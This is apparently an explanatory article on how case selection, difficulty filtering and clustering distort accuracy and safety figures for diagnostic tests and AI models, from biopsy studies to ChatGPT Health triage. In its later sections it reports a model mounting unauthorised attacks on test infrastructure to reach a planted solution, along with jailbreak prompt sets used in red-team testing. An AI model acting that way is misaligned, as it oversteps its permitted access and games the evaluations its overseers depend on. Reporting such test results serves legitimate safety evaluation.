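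The correction assumes that, among patients with the same recorded results, those who had the biopsy are no more or less likely to be ill than those who didn't. But doctors often decide partly on things that nobody writes down, such as how unwell a patient looks. Suppose such impressions helped them choose which 83 patients with a negative test to biopsy, and so they found 10 who were ill. The correction would then estimate that the test missed 100 ill patients, when it really missed 20, and would give a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure would have been 89%, which is much closer to the true 80%. If the doctors had recorded their suspicions, the researcher could have applied the correction separately to patients who worried them and patients who didn't.

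Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can depend on one or two people. In the example, a random 10% sample of the patients who tested negative has about a one in eight chance of including none of the 20 missed patients, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. If the sample includes four of them, the corrected sensitivity will be 67%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom received the reference standard. The true area under the curve was 0.75. The corrected values averaged close to that, but the middle 95% of studies ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A fully verified study of only about 100 people would have been as precise.

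Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published work. In a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, 122 of 435 participants had the reference examination, and the reported sensitivity after correction was 100%. One missed case among the examined participants would have cut it to 70%. A much larger study of heart scans found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, which would have changed by only about three points if there had been 25 or 40 missed cases. Readers should therefore check how many missed cases a corrected figure is based on, since a large total number of patients doesn't guarantee a stable estimate.

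Sometimes patients who test negative receive a different reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels and the study's main reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A patient whose small clot dissolved by itself would have counted as a correct negative. When the standard for negatives is weaker, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high.

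The surest remedy is to give everyone the reference standard. Biesheuvel and colleagues used a study of 1,295 consecutive patients whose family doctors suspected a clot in the leg. All of them had ultrasound, and 289 had a clot. The researchers then drew smaller samples, each with all 289 patients who had clots and 289 of the 1,006 who did not. In such a sample, about 60% of positive results on a blood test for clots appeared to be correct. The researchers knew how many patients without clots they had left out, so they could correct for this by counting each one they had included 3.48 times. The figure then fell to 30%, the same as in the full group. A researcher who collects cases and controls from hospital files usually can't make this correction, because nobody knows how many people had the original complaint.

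### Patients without a usable result

A patient can pass every earlier selection step and still drop out because the input is unusable. AI for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, analyzes photographs of the back of the eye, and a small pupil or a clouded lens can spoil the picture. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of such software in poorer countries, in which about 30 studies had excluded unreadable images from their results.

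In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) included patients whose photographs were missing or unusable. They tested two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. Staff took the photographs without drops to widen the pupils. For the reference standard, an ophthalmologist examined every patient's eyes with the pupils widened. Staff could get no photographs from 98 patients and too few for IDx-DR from another 35. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 more, leaving 1,145 patients (67%) with a result. RetCAD scored everyone with a photograph, including those whose images it marked as poor.

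The table shows how well each system detected disease that was more than mild. The last column follows from the study's counts.

| | Patients with a result | All patients, no result counted as an error | All patients, no result leads to referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR sensitivity | 90% | 53% | 94% |
| IDx-DR specificity | 83% | 57% | 57% |
| RetCAD sensitivity | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| RetCAD specificity | 94% | 90% | 90% |

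IDx-DR looks far more sensitive than RetCAD among patients who get a result, but less sensitive if every missing result counts as an error. Which is safer depends on what the clinic does with patients who get no result. If it sends them all to an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR misses 18 of the 313 patients with disease, and RetCAD misses about 80. But a clinic using IDx-DR this way has to refer 900 patients, or 52% of the total. Someone who had planned from the usable images alone would have expected to refer 29%.

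IDx-DR gave no result for 42% of patients with more than mild disease and for 31% of the others, so dropping the unreadable images removes sicker patients disproportionately. Age may be part of the reason, since the patients with more severe disease were older on average, and older eyes are often harder to photograph.

A system that never rejects an image can hide the problem. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested other software in ten Danish family practices. Human assessors judged 18.6% of the images too poor to grade, but the software flagged none of them. It detected 14 of 19 diseased eyes (74% sensitivity) when the researchers kept all images, and 12 of 15 (80%) when they left out the poor ones. With so few diseased eyes, that difference could easily be due to chance. Of the study's 220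 patients, 37 never had the reference examination. The researchers also dropped images when two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether disease was present, which is most likely in borderline cases.

Software and human graders can also differ on which images are readable. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Google's ARDA software could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients' images for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. If a study excludes whatever the software rejects, the software partly determines which cases it is tested on.

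### Questions that doctors sent to specialists

When tests of medical language models draw on hospital records, referral and verification also limit which cases they include. One of the most careful of these tests is NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how often a model's advice could harm a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the medical record. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

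Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and chose ten of the most consulted specialties. Three physicians read randomly drawn consultations, selected 149 with enough detail and clinical significance, and rewrote them to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then reviewed each case, and it entered the benchmark only if all of them approved both the case and its recommended answer. In 61% of cases the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details. The final set has ten cases per specialty, whatever that specialty's share of the original questions.

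These steps push the harm rate in different directions. Doctors write to specialists about puzzling patients, so the cases are probably harder than those in ordinary primary care. Wu and colleagues describe them as "low acuity but perplexing" and warn that the results may not apply to straightforward visits or hospital inpatients. But the added details may have made the cases easier, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and requiring specialists to agree removes questions on which experts differ. Nobody has measured the net effect. A model with severe errors in 10% of NOHARM cases could plausibly have a higher or lower rate on the questions doctors actually type into it.

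The largest gap is in cases that doctors never ask about. A doctor who is wrongly sure that a patient's rash is harmless sends no question, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would make the same mistake with that patient. Also missing are emergencies that go straight to hospital and people who never see a doctor and ask a chatbot instead. NOHARM's cases come with a doctor's summary and a specific question, so they can't test whether a model can draw out the facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter.

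### Cases that were worth publishing

Many medical benchmarks use published case reports, which are easy to obtain and come with an answer. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MedCaseAgent* that a reported case has to be rare, unique or clinically significant enough to teach doctors something new. They collected 154,872 such reports to train and test a system that writes case reports. They also required good images, which narrowed the selection further.

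The most popular source is a series of case records from Massachusetts General Hospital in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as diagnostic puzzles that generally end in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Its test set started with 326 of these cases and excluded 23 that were mainly about patient management. A case can enter such a set only if a patient with an unusual disease reached the hospital and the doctors identified the disease. This excludes patients whose illness was never explained and those who left with a wrong diagnosis that nobody discovered.

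Healthy patients are missing as well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), from Microsoft, turned 304 of these records into an interactive test in which a system asks questions and orders investigations. The best configuration diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. Generalist physicians, working without search engines or colleagues, diagnosed 19.9% correctly on the 56 most recent records. The paper warns that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so it couldn't measure false positives. Suppose a system wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 10% of people with ordinary headaches. If one headache patient in 1,000 has such a disease, the system raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. The benchmark would give the same score to a system that raised only one.

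A published case differs from what a model would see in use because its author already knew the diagnosis when choosing which details to include. Chu and colleagues tried to undo this by breaking finished reports into fragments that resemble a doctor's rough notes. That removes the polished argument, but it can't restore a misleading symptom that the author left out. *AI Consilium* (2026), which also uses the journal's records to test medical advice from language models, lists the records' lack of routine documentation and time pressure among its limitations. It adds that models may have seen these public cases in training, which could raise their scores for a reason unrelated to difficulty.

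### Conversations that users flagged

Users of earlier models determined which cases could enter one of the GPT-5.5 card's tests, because OpenAI drew the cases from conversations they had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per response. OpenAI says it chose these conversations to capture cases especially prone to error and that they don't represent all traffic.

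A conversation enters this set only if a user noticed the error and reported it. People notice some errors much more readily than others. A programmer finds out within seconds that a command doesn't exist, while a patient may never learn that a chatbot gave the wrong interval between two doses. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors about commands and 1,000 about doses, and users flag 20% of the command errors and 0.5% of the dose errors. The test set then contains 200 conversations about commands and five about doses. Dose errors are half of the total but supply only 2.4% of the cases, so a new model could get much worse at doses with hardly any change in its score. An error so convincing that nobody doubts it never enters the set. The set also depends on where earlier models failed, so it is poorly suited to finding subjects on which only the new model goes wrong.

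When testers examine only the conversations that users flagged, the result is verification bias, with users in the place of the diagnostic test. The remedy is the same as in diagnostic studies, which is to check a random sample of the cases that were not flagged. Suppose users flag 1,000 conversations out of a million, and 800 of those contain an error. If testers then check 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and find errors in 20, they can estimate that about 20,000 errors went unnoticed, or 25 for each one that users caught. This works only if the testers can recognise errors that the users could not.

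OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on representative ChatGPT conversations, whether or not anyone had flagged them, and looked for several kinds of deceptive behaviour. The results suggested that the model fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 did. Fabrication is a narrower category than factual error, so the two results don't strictly conflict. OpenAI suspects that some of the apparent fabrications were false positives that arose because it had removed personal details from the conversations before the test.

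## Filtering cases by difficulty

Most ordinary conversations are easy for current language models, so a test made up of them produces few errors and barely distinguishes between models. Test builders therefore often run several models on a pool of candidate cases and drop the cases that every model passes. OpenAI similarly introduced the hard conversations behind GPT-5.5's harassment score because its models were getting close to full marks on the earlier tests.

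A case that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help rank the models, and running it costs money. For a claim about safety in use, though, those passes are the evidence that failures are rare. A *difficulty filter* drops these cases, which raises the measured error rate. Some evaluation builders also apply an *agreement filter*, which drops cases on which experts disagree. Experts tend to disagree on hard cases, so this filter usually lowers the measured error rate.

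### How the two filters move the rate

If a difficulty filter removes a share d of the cases, and none of the models used in the filtering failed on any of them, each of those models has the same number of errors over fewer cases. Its error rate therefore rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − d).

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, filtered a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, such as food, transit rules and public figures. They ran seven models on 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. Removing the other 36% multiplied every model's error rate by 1.57, raising it from 16% to 25% for the best model and from 34% to 53% for the weakest. The filter has much less effect when few questions are easy for every model. In another of their trials, dropping the questions every model had answered correctly changed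 the top scores by only 0.6% to 3%.

Keeping only the cases on which experts agree can have just as large an effect in the other direction. If experts agree on 800 of 1,000 cases, and a system fails on 5% of those and 25% of the other 200, its error rate is 9% on the full set and 5% after the filter. Benchmark builders have a good reason to use this filter, since grading requires a correct answer and a disputed case may not have one. NOHARM's harm rates, for example, leave out the questions that divided its specialist reviewers, but users will still bring disputed cases to the system.

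*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used both filters in a test of whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. It included a language only if educated native speakers broadly agree on what is grammatical in it. This ruled out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Professional linguists then wrote sentences around difficult points of grammar, checked one another's work and kept those that were hardest for leading models.

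The best of more than 50 models reached 0.36 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a scale on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. That would mean about 68% of its answers were right if half the sentences were faulty and the model erred equally often on faulty and correct ones. The linguists picked these sentences because models struggle with them, so an editor can't infer from the score how often a model would miss an ordinary mistake. The score also isn't evidence about Kurdish. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour languages with institutional support.

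Filtering for difficulty raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, so builders who do it especially need to check their answers. Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, and the key is wrong on another 100 that the model gets right. The model is marked wrong on all 300, and if the builder keeps only those questions, the share with wrong keys rises from 1% to a third. Huang and colleagues checked each answer against its source text before filtering, and 256 of 2,939 questions failed the check.

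### Regression to the mean

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of the failures that a difficulty filter picks up are bad luck. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of failing each of 900 items and a 60% chance of failing each of another 100. If the builder runs the model once and keeps the items it failed, the filtered set will contain, on average, 45 items from the first group and 60 from the second.

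| | Items | Failures in the first run (kept) | Failures when the model answers the kept items again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **105** | **38.25** |

The model's error rate on the kept items is 100% by definition in the run that selected them. When the same model answers them again, it fails on an average of 38.25 of the 105, or about 36%. Its error rate on the full set is 10.5%. The 45 easy items were kept because the model happened to fail them once, and it will usually answer them correctly the next time. This is *regression to the mean*: when an extreme result is partly due to chance, the next one tends to be less extreme.

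The size of the drop depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Let m be the average failure probability over all items and v its variance. The expected error rate on the second run is m + v/m. If all items are equally hard, v is zero and the expected rate is the same as on the full set, because only chance determined which items failed the first run. The rate stays at 100% if the model always fails on some items and never on the others.

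Repeated runs make the filter more accurate. If the builder keeps only items that the model fails twice in a row, about 38 remain, and 94% of them are hard, compared with 57% after a single run. On a third run, the model fails 57% of these remaining items, close to the 60% error rate for hard items alone.

Huang and colleagues doubled the limit on how much text a model could write before answering questions on accounting and audit law. The model then gave a readable answer to 130 questions on which it had previously reached the limit. But it failed to give one for 103 others that it had answered readably before, and its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. If they had rerun only the questions that had no readable answer the first time, they would have seen the 130 new answers but none of the 103 new failures.

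### Comparing a new model with the filter models

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model tests a successor on the 105 kept items and compares the result with the old model's stored answers. Almost any successor will appear much better. Even an exact copy of the old model would appear to cut the error rate from 100% to 36%.

Running the old model again removes that illusion, but the comparison is still unfair because the kept items come from the old model's weak spots. A new model with the same 10.5% error rate on the full set and unrelated weak spots would fail on about 10.5% of the kept items, against 36% for the old model. Even one that fails on 20% of the full set, almost twice the old model's rate, would fail on fewer of the kept items than the old model.

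Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller than this. Huang and colleagues tested for it by leaving out each model in turn, filtering the questions with the other six, and scoring the model they had left out. They report results for six models, and the table compares these with each model's score on the final benchmark, which that model had been used to filter.

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Questions it helped select | Questions selected without it |
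|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 46.9% | 52.9% |

Every model scores 0.8 to 6 points higher on questions it had no part in selecting. The difference is largest for Llama-3.3-70B, since 191 of the benchmark's 1,696 questions were included because Llama alone got them wrong. A new model of the same ability could therefore score several points higher than Llama on the benchmark.

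Huang and colleagues were more reassuring, concluding that there was almost no bias because the mid-ranking models, when left out, scored within three points of the average of the other six. But that comparison mixes the effect of the filter with differences in ability. Comparing each model with itself, as in the table, separates the two. They also report that the order of the models stayed the same. That is nearly true, but Nemotron leads Gemma-3 by 0.8 points on the full set and trails it by 0.2 when each is left out.

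Huang and colleagues then tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had played no part in the filtering. It scored 72.0% on the full set, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B, but both scored 59.0% on the filtered set. The paper treats the ranking as preserved, but gemma's small lead disappeared because of the filter. Qwen failed about 50 of the 969 easy questions that were discarded, while gemma, as one of the filter models, had by definition passed them all. A new model could get all 969 wrong without any effect on its benchmark score.

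OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, has the same problem. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. On the cybersecurity prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI notes that earlier models would be expected to have lower rates on a set built to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the prompts still target the weaknesses of older models. OpenAI also ran a fairer test, in which the attacker adapts to each model's replies and so targets that model's own weaknesses. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

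A difficulty filter also goes out of date. Huang and colleagues fixed their seven filter models on 24 August 2026, when the best scored 74.6% on the filtered questions. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on their public leaderboard had passed that score, and the best had reached 91.6%. The benchmark still separated strong models from weak ones, but its "hard" questions were the ones that had been hard for the August models. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the date and the filter models along with the scores.

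### How far a difficulty mix can distort a comparison

Sun and colleagues derived a bound of L × W on the distortion in the gap between two models. L is how fast the gap changes with difficulty, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's mix of difficulties and the target mix. The proof works by shifting the benchmark's weight to match the target mix. Shifting a small piece of weight from difficulty u to difficulty v changes that piece's contribution to the gap by at most L times the distance between u and v, and these changes add up to at most L × W.

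Suppose a new model is 10 points worse than the old one on the easiest cases and 30 points better on the hardest, and the gap changes linearly in between. L is then 0.4. After difficulty filtering, the benchmark cases have an average difficulty of 0.8, while the cases in use average 0.2. If the two mixes otherwise have the same shape, W is 0.6. The new model leads by 22 points on the benchmark and trails by 2 points in use. The distortion is 24 points, which equals L × W, so no smaller bound would hold in general.

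The ranking can't flip if the gap on the target mix exceeds L × W. Testers rarely know that gap, but a benchmark lead larger than L × W also guarantees a lead in use. In the example, the lead of 22 points is just below the required 24, and the ranking does flip. To use this guarantee, testers need to estimate L, which takes enough cases at every level of difficulty to see how the gap changes.

It also requires a measure of difficulty. For most of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models of very different sizes on every question, up to 32 times each. They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

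P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The method estimates both together, so a question's difficulty takes account of how capable the models that failed on it are. Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties from 0 to 1 within each benchmark, so a question at 0.5 in one benchmark may be much harder than a question at 0.5 in another.

For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, W was 0.157 when the target was an even spread of difficulty. If L is 0.4, this allows a distortion of up to 6.3 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

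Sun and colleagues also justify an even spread mathematically. If a tester knows the average gap between two models but not where on the scale it lies, any uneven mix gives too little weight to some region, and the better model's whole advantage might lie there. Only an even spread avoids this problem. It's a sensible default for a general leaderboard, though Sun and colleagues do not claim that it suits every purpose. It doesn't reflect real use well, because easy cases usually dominate there. A benchmark with a perfectly even spread could still be far from the mix that a hospital or a chatbot company needs.

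Gaps in a benchmark's difficulty scale can also hide changes in a model's ability. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, testers can't count on detecting the improvement, however often they repeat the test. The same reasoning applies when a model gets worse. A difficulty filter opens a gap at the easy end of the scale, so it can hide a decline on the cases that make up most of the model's use. Even with 164 programming problems, the HumanEval benchmark has a gap that covers 16.5% of its scale. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill such gaps in eight benchmarks. Adding three new questions per benchmark cut the combined width of the three largest gaps by a third on average.

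These results all assume that cases of equal difficulty are interchangeable. A question about drug doses and a question about medical history may be equally hard for the average model, while one model is dangerously weak on doses. Matching the benchmark's difficulty to the target mix wouldn't correct for a shortage of dose questions.

### Harassment on hard prompts and in ordinary traffic

OpenAI's two harassment rates for GPT-5.5 have different denominators: 17.8% of its hard conversations, and 0.056% of all turns in representative traffic.

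The traffic rate is the share of turns on which harassment could arise, multiplied by the failure rate on those turns. If the model failed on 17.8% of those turns in ordinary use, those turns would make up about one in 320 of all turns. If they made up one in 20, the model would fail on 1.1% of them. Both possibilities fit the published rates, so the ratio of about 300 between the test and traffic rates doesn't show how much harder the test conversations are.

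The traffic rate indicates the overall volume of failures, about 560 potential violations per million turns from the model alone. OpenAI expects fewer in practice because other safeguards block some of them. The rate doesn't give the risk for any particular user. Someone who spends every evening writing angry messages about a former colleague will encounter far more of these failures than the average user.

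A rate this low also depends heavily on the grader. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 2,000, a model that never broke the rules would have a measured violation rate of 0.05%. The same fault would barely change a rate of 17.8%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

Engineers can use the 17.8% to find failures to fix, and it can be used to compare models that OpenAI ran on the same version of the test. It is a poor basis for anything else, as later results for GPT-5.5 show. In July 2026 OpenAI merged the harassment and hate tests and scored GPT-5.5 again. The model scored 1.000 on the merged test, up from 0.822 and 0.868 on the separate ones. Its score on simulated conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 to 0.820. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and data change between cards, and that it tests the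 latest version of each model.

Both cards reported the same mental health test scores for GPT-5.4 and older models. In the July table, performance therefore appears to drop from 0.985 for GPT-5.4 to 0.820 for GPT-5.5, while in the April table the two models are nearly tied.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, on its sets of hard cases and also forecast the model's behaviour by replaying recent conversations. The two methods gave conflicting results. For GPT-5.5, hard cases and ordinary traffic had already led to opposite conclusions about harassment.

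| | Safe outputs on hard cases, GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Forecast change in violations in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 94.4% → 94.8% | up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns |
| Gore | 80.0% → 70.8% | no significant change reported |
| Mental health | 82.0% → 99.1% | down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns |

The two methods agree only for mental health. The evidence is modest because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once. Still, a developer who had only the hard sets would have worried about gore and overlooked sexual content.

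Hard cases can exaggerate the size of a change even when ordinary cases show a change in the same direction. OpenAI took the most difficult problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second solution in the test's infrastructure, where a model could reach it only through an unauthorised attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted such an attack in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the two results do not measure the same thing, but the replay is much closer to what a company would see if it switched models. OpenAI cautions that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

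### Health scores on filtered and unfiltered sets

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to health questions, has several versions. A grader awards points for meeting written criteria, such as telling the user when to seek emergency care. HealthBench Hard contains conversations that are difficult for models. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agreed on, so both the cases and the grading are filtered by agreement. HealthBench Professional covers tasks for clinicians. OpenAI's scores, out of 100, show how much the version matters. The GPT-5 row comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card.

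| | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 95.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

A company could present GPT-5.5 as nearly faultless by quoting only its Consensus score, and a critic could present it as failing most of the time by quoting only its Hard score. Neither score measures how often the model gives harmful advice, since a reply can lose points for omitting something merely useful. Because the criteria differ between versions, the 64-point gap between Hard and Consensus can't be attributed to case selection alone.

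OpenAI also deducts points for long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, it deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus. GPT-5.5's replies averaged about 2,300 characters, which lowered its score by 2.3 points on Hard and 0.1 on Consensus, a tiny part of the difference between the two scores. The adjustment matters more for comparisons over time. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score on Hard rose from 34.7 to 36.6, but the unadjusted score fell from 41.6 to 34.2, because Astra's replies are much shorter.

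Over the same period, Consensus hardly moved and Professional rose by 18.5 points. OpenAI now recommends Professional for tracking progress because it believes scores on the original HealthBench are close to the limit set by noise. Professional is also filtered by difficulty. OpenAI included about 3.5 times as many cases that were difficult for its recent models as a random draw would have contained. Some of the later models' gains may therefore come from the filter, but most are probably real, since OpenAI found that gains on Professional predicted gains on its internal tests.

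## Few distinct cases behind many responses: the ChatGPT Health triage study

Researchers outside an AI company can't draw on its users' conversations, so they often write their own test cases. In medicine these are usually *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented patients. The writer decides how ill the patient is and which symptoms the patient mentions. Vignettes take clinicians time to write and check, so researchers may run each one in many variants. The number of responses can then far exceed the number of distinct cases.

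*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January 2026. OpenAI offers the service to the public for health guidance, including advice on how soon to see a doctor, which clinicians call *triage*. The study reported that in 52% of emergencies ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, an error called *under-triage*.

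Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the lead author's institution, reported 960 interactions and under-triage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It did not state how many emergency cases the researchers had written. The OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, broadened the claim to failure in "over half of serious cases". If "serious" includes the study's clear-cut urgent cases as well as its emergencies, the failure rate is 16% (35 of 224 responses).

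### Four vignettes, two conditions

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They then varied four details: whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, passed on a misleading opinion such as a friend's reassurance, and faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two settings, so each vignette had 16 variants, or 960 in total.

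In every prompt, ChatGPT Health was asked to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set a single correct level for 30 "clear" vignettes and two acceptable neighbouring levels for 30 "edge" vignettes. Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies, and they described two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses to these four vignettes.

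The counts come from the study's supplement, which also covers four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested later.

| Under-triaged responses | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health identified slightly high carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign that breathing is failing, but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

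Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma results fit this explanation, but the ketoacidosis results support it only weakly, since the system got 27 of those 32 responses right.

### How the choice of cases sets the figure

Pooling all six conditions gives a failure rate of 17% (33 of 192). The system's answers are the same in both calculations, but asthma makes up half of the emergencies in the first and a sixth in the second. Ten more textbook emergencies without a failure would lower the rate to 6%. If the researchers had instead added three scenarios as hard as the asthma one to the original two, the rate would have been 73%.

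Estimating a rate for the public would require knowing how common each kind of emergency is among people who consult ChatGPT Health, and neither set of cases provides this. Obvious emergencies may be rare among these users, because someone with a drooping face and a limp arm is likely to call an ambulance. If so, the 17% figure gives textbook emergencies too much weight. Both figures are also rates per emergency, and as with harassment, the rate per conversation would be far lower.

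The under-triage rate also depends heavily on which cases are classed as edge cases. Twelve further scenarios, including appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, were classed this way, and the study accepted either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now" for them. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in 73% of those 384 responses, which the study scored as correct. If the physicians had required the emergency department for all 12, the under-triage rate across these cases and the original emergencies would have been about 70%. Under the study's actual labels, the rate for the same responses is 35 of 448, or 8%.

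ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home. That figure averages 95% for the versions that gave only symptoms and 34% for the versions that included test results. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no test results, so weighting the two versions equally probably understates how often the system would make this error with them.

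The mix of authored cases can instead raise a system's score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found an overall accuracy of 89% for six models on 50 vignettes, half of which called for immediate emergency care. The models generally recognised the emergencies but had more trouble separating routine appointments from home observation, so a set with fewer emergencies would probably have given a lower score. The paper includes a caution to interpret the 89% in light of this mix.

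### Clustering and effective sample size

Sixteen responses to nearly the same text contain less information than responses to 16 different emergencies. If the system misjudges the asthma patient once, it will probably misjudge the same patient without insurance. Statisticians call such a group of related results a *cluster* and measure the similarity within it by the *intracluster correlation*, ρ. This is 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if all responses to the same vignette are the same.

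Let each response have variance σ². The average of m independent responses has variance σ²/m. If every two responses in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger:

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would yield an equally precise estimate. With 16 variants per vignette and an illustrative ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13. The 64 emergency responses then give an estimate about as precise as one from five independent cases (64 / 13 ≈ 4.9).

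Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 63% for the under-triage rate. The same method with an effective sample size of five gives 18% to 84%.

Estimated from the published counts for the four vignettes, ρ is about 0.6, though four clusters are too few to estimate it well. A ρ of 0.6 would raise the effective sample size to about six. But the two asthma vignettes describe the same attack, so treating each condition as one cluster of 32 responses is arguably more accurate. The estimated ρ is then about 0.67, and the effective sample size falls to three.

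More variants would hardly help. With k vignettes, the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is five in the example, however many variants each vignette has. Sixty-four different emergencies with one response each would have required the same number of queries and supported the narrower interval, but clinicians would have had to write and label 16 times as many emergency vignettes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for clustering by resampling whole vignettes to calculate confidence intervals, which keeps related responses together. However, they report the 52% in the abstract without an interval. Resampling the four emergency vignettes in this way gives a range of about 16% to 88%. Even this range assumes that the vignettes were drawn at random from a larger population of emergencies, but the researchers chose them.

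The variants do serve their main purpose of testing whether details that should be irrelevant change the advice. Because each vignette appears with and without the misleading opinion, differences in difficulty between vignettes cancel out. In edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without the opinion and 13.3% with it. The design had less power to detect an effect of race. The estimated difference in under-triage between Black and white patients was 2.7 percentage points, but the data are compatible with differences from about −8 to +14 points.

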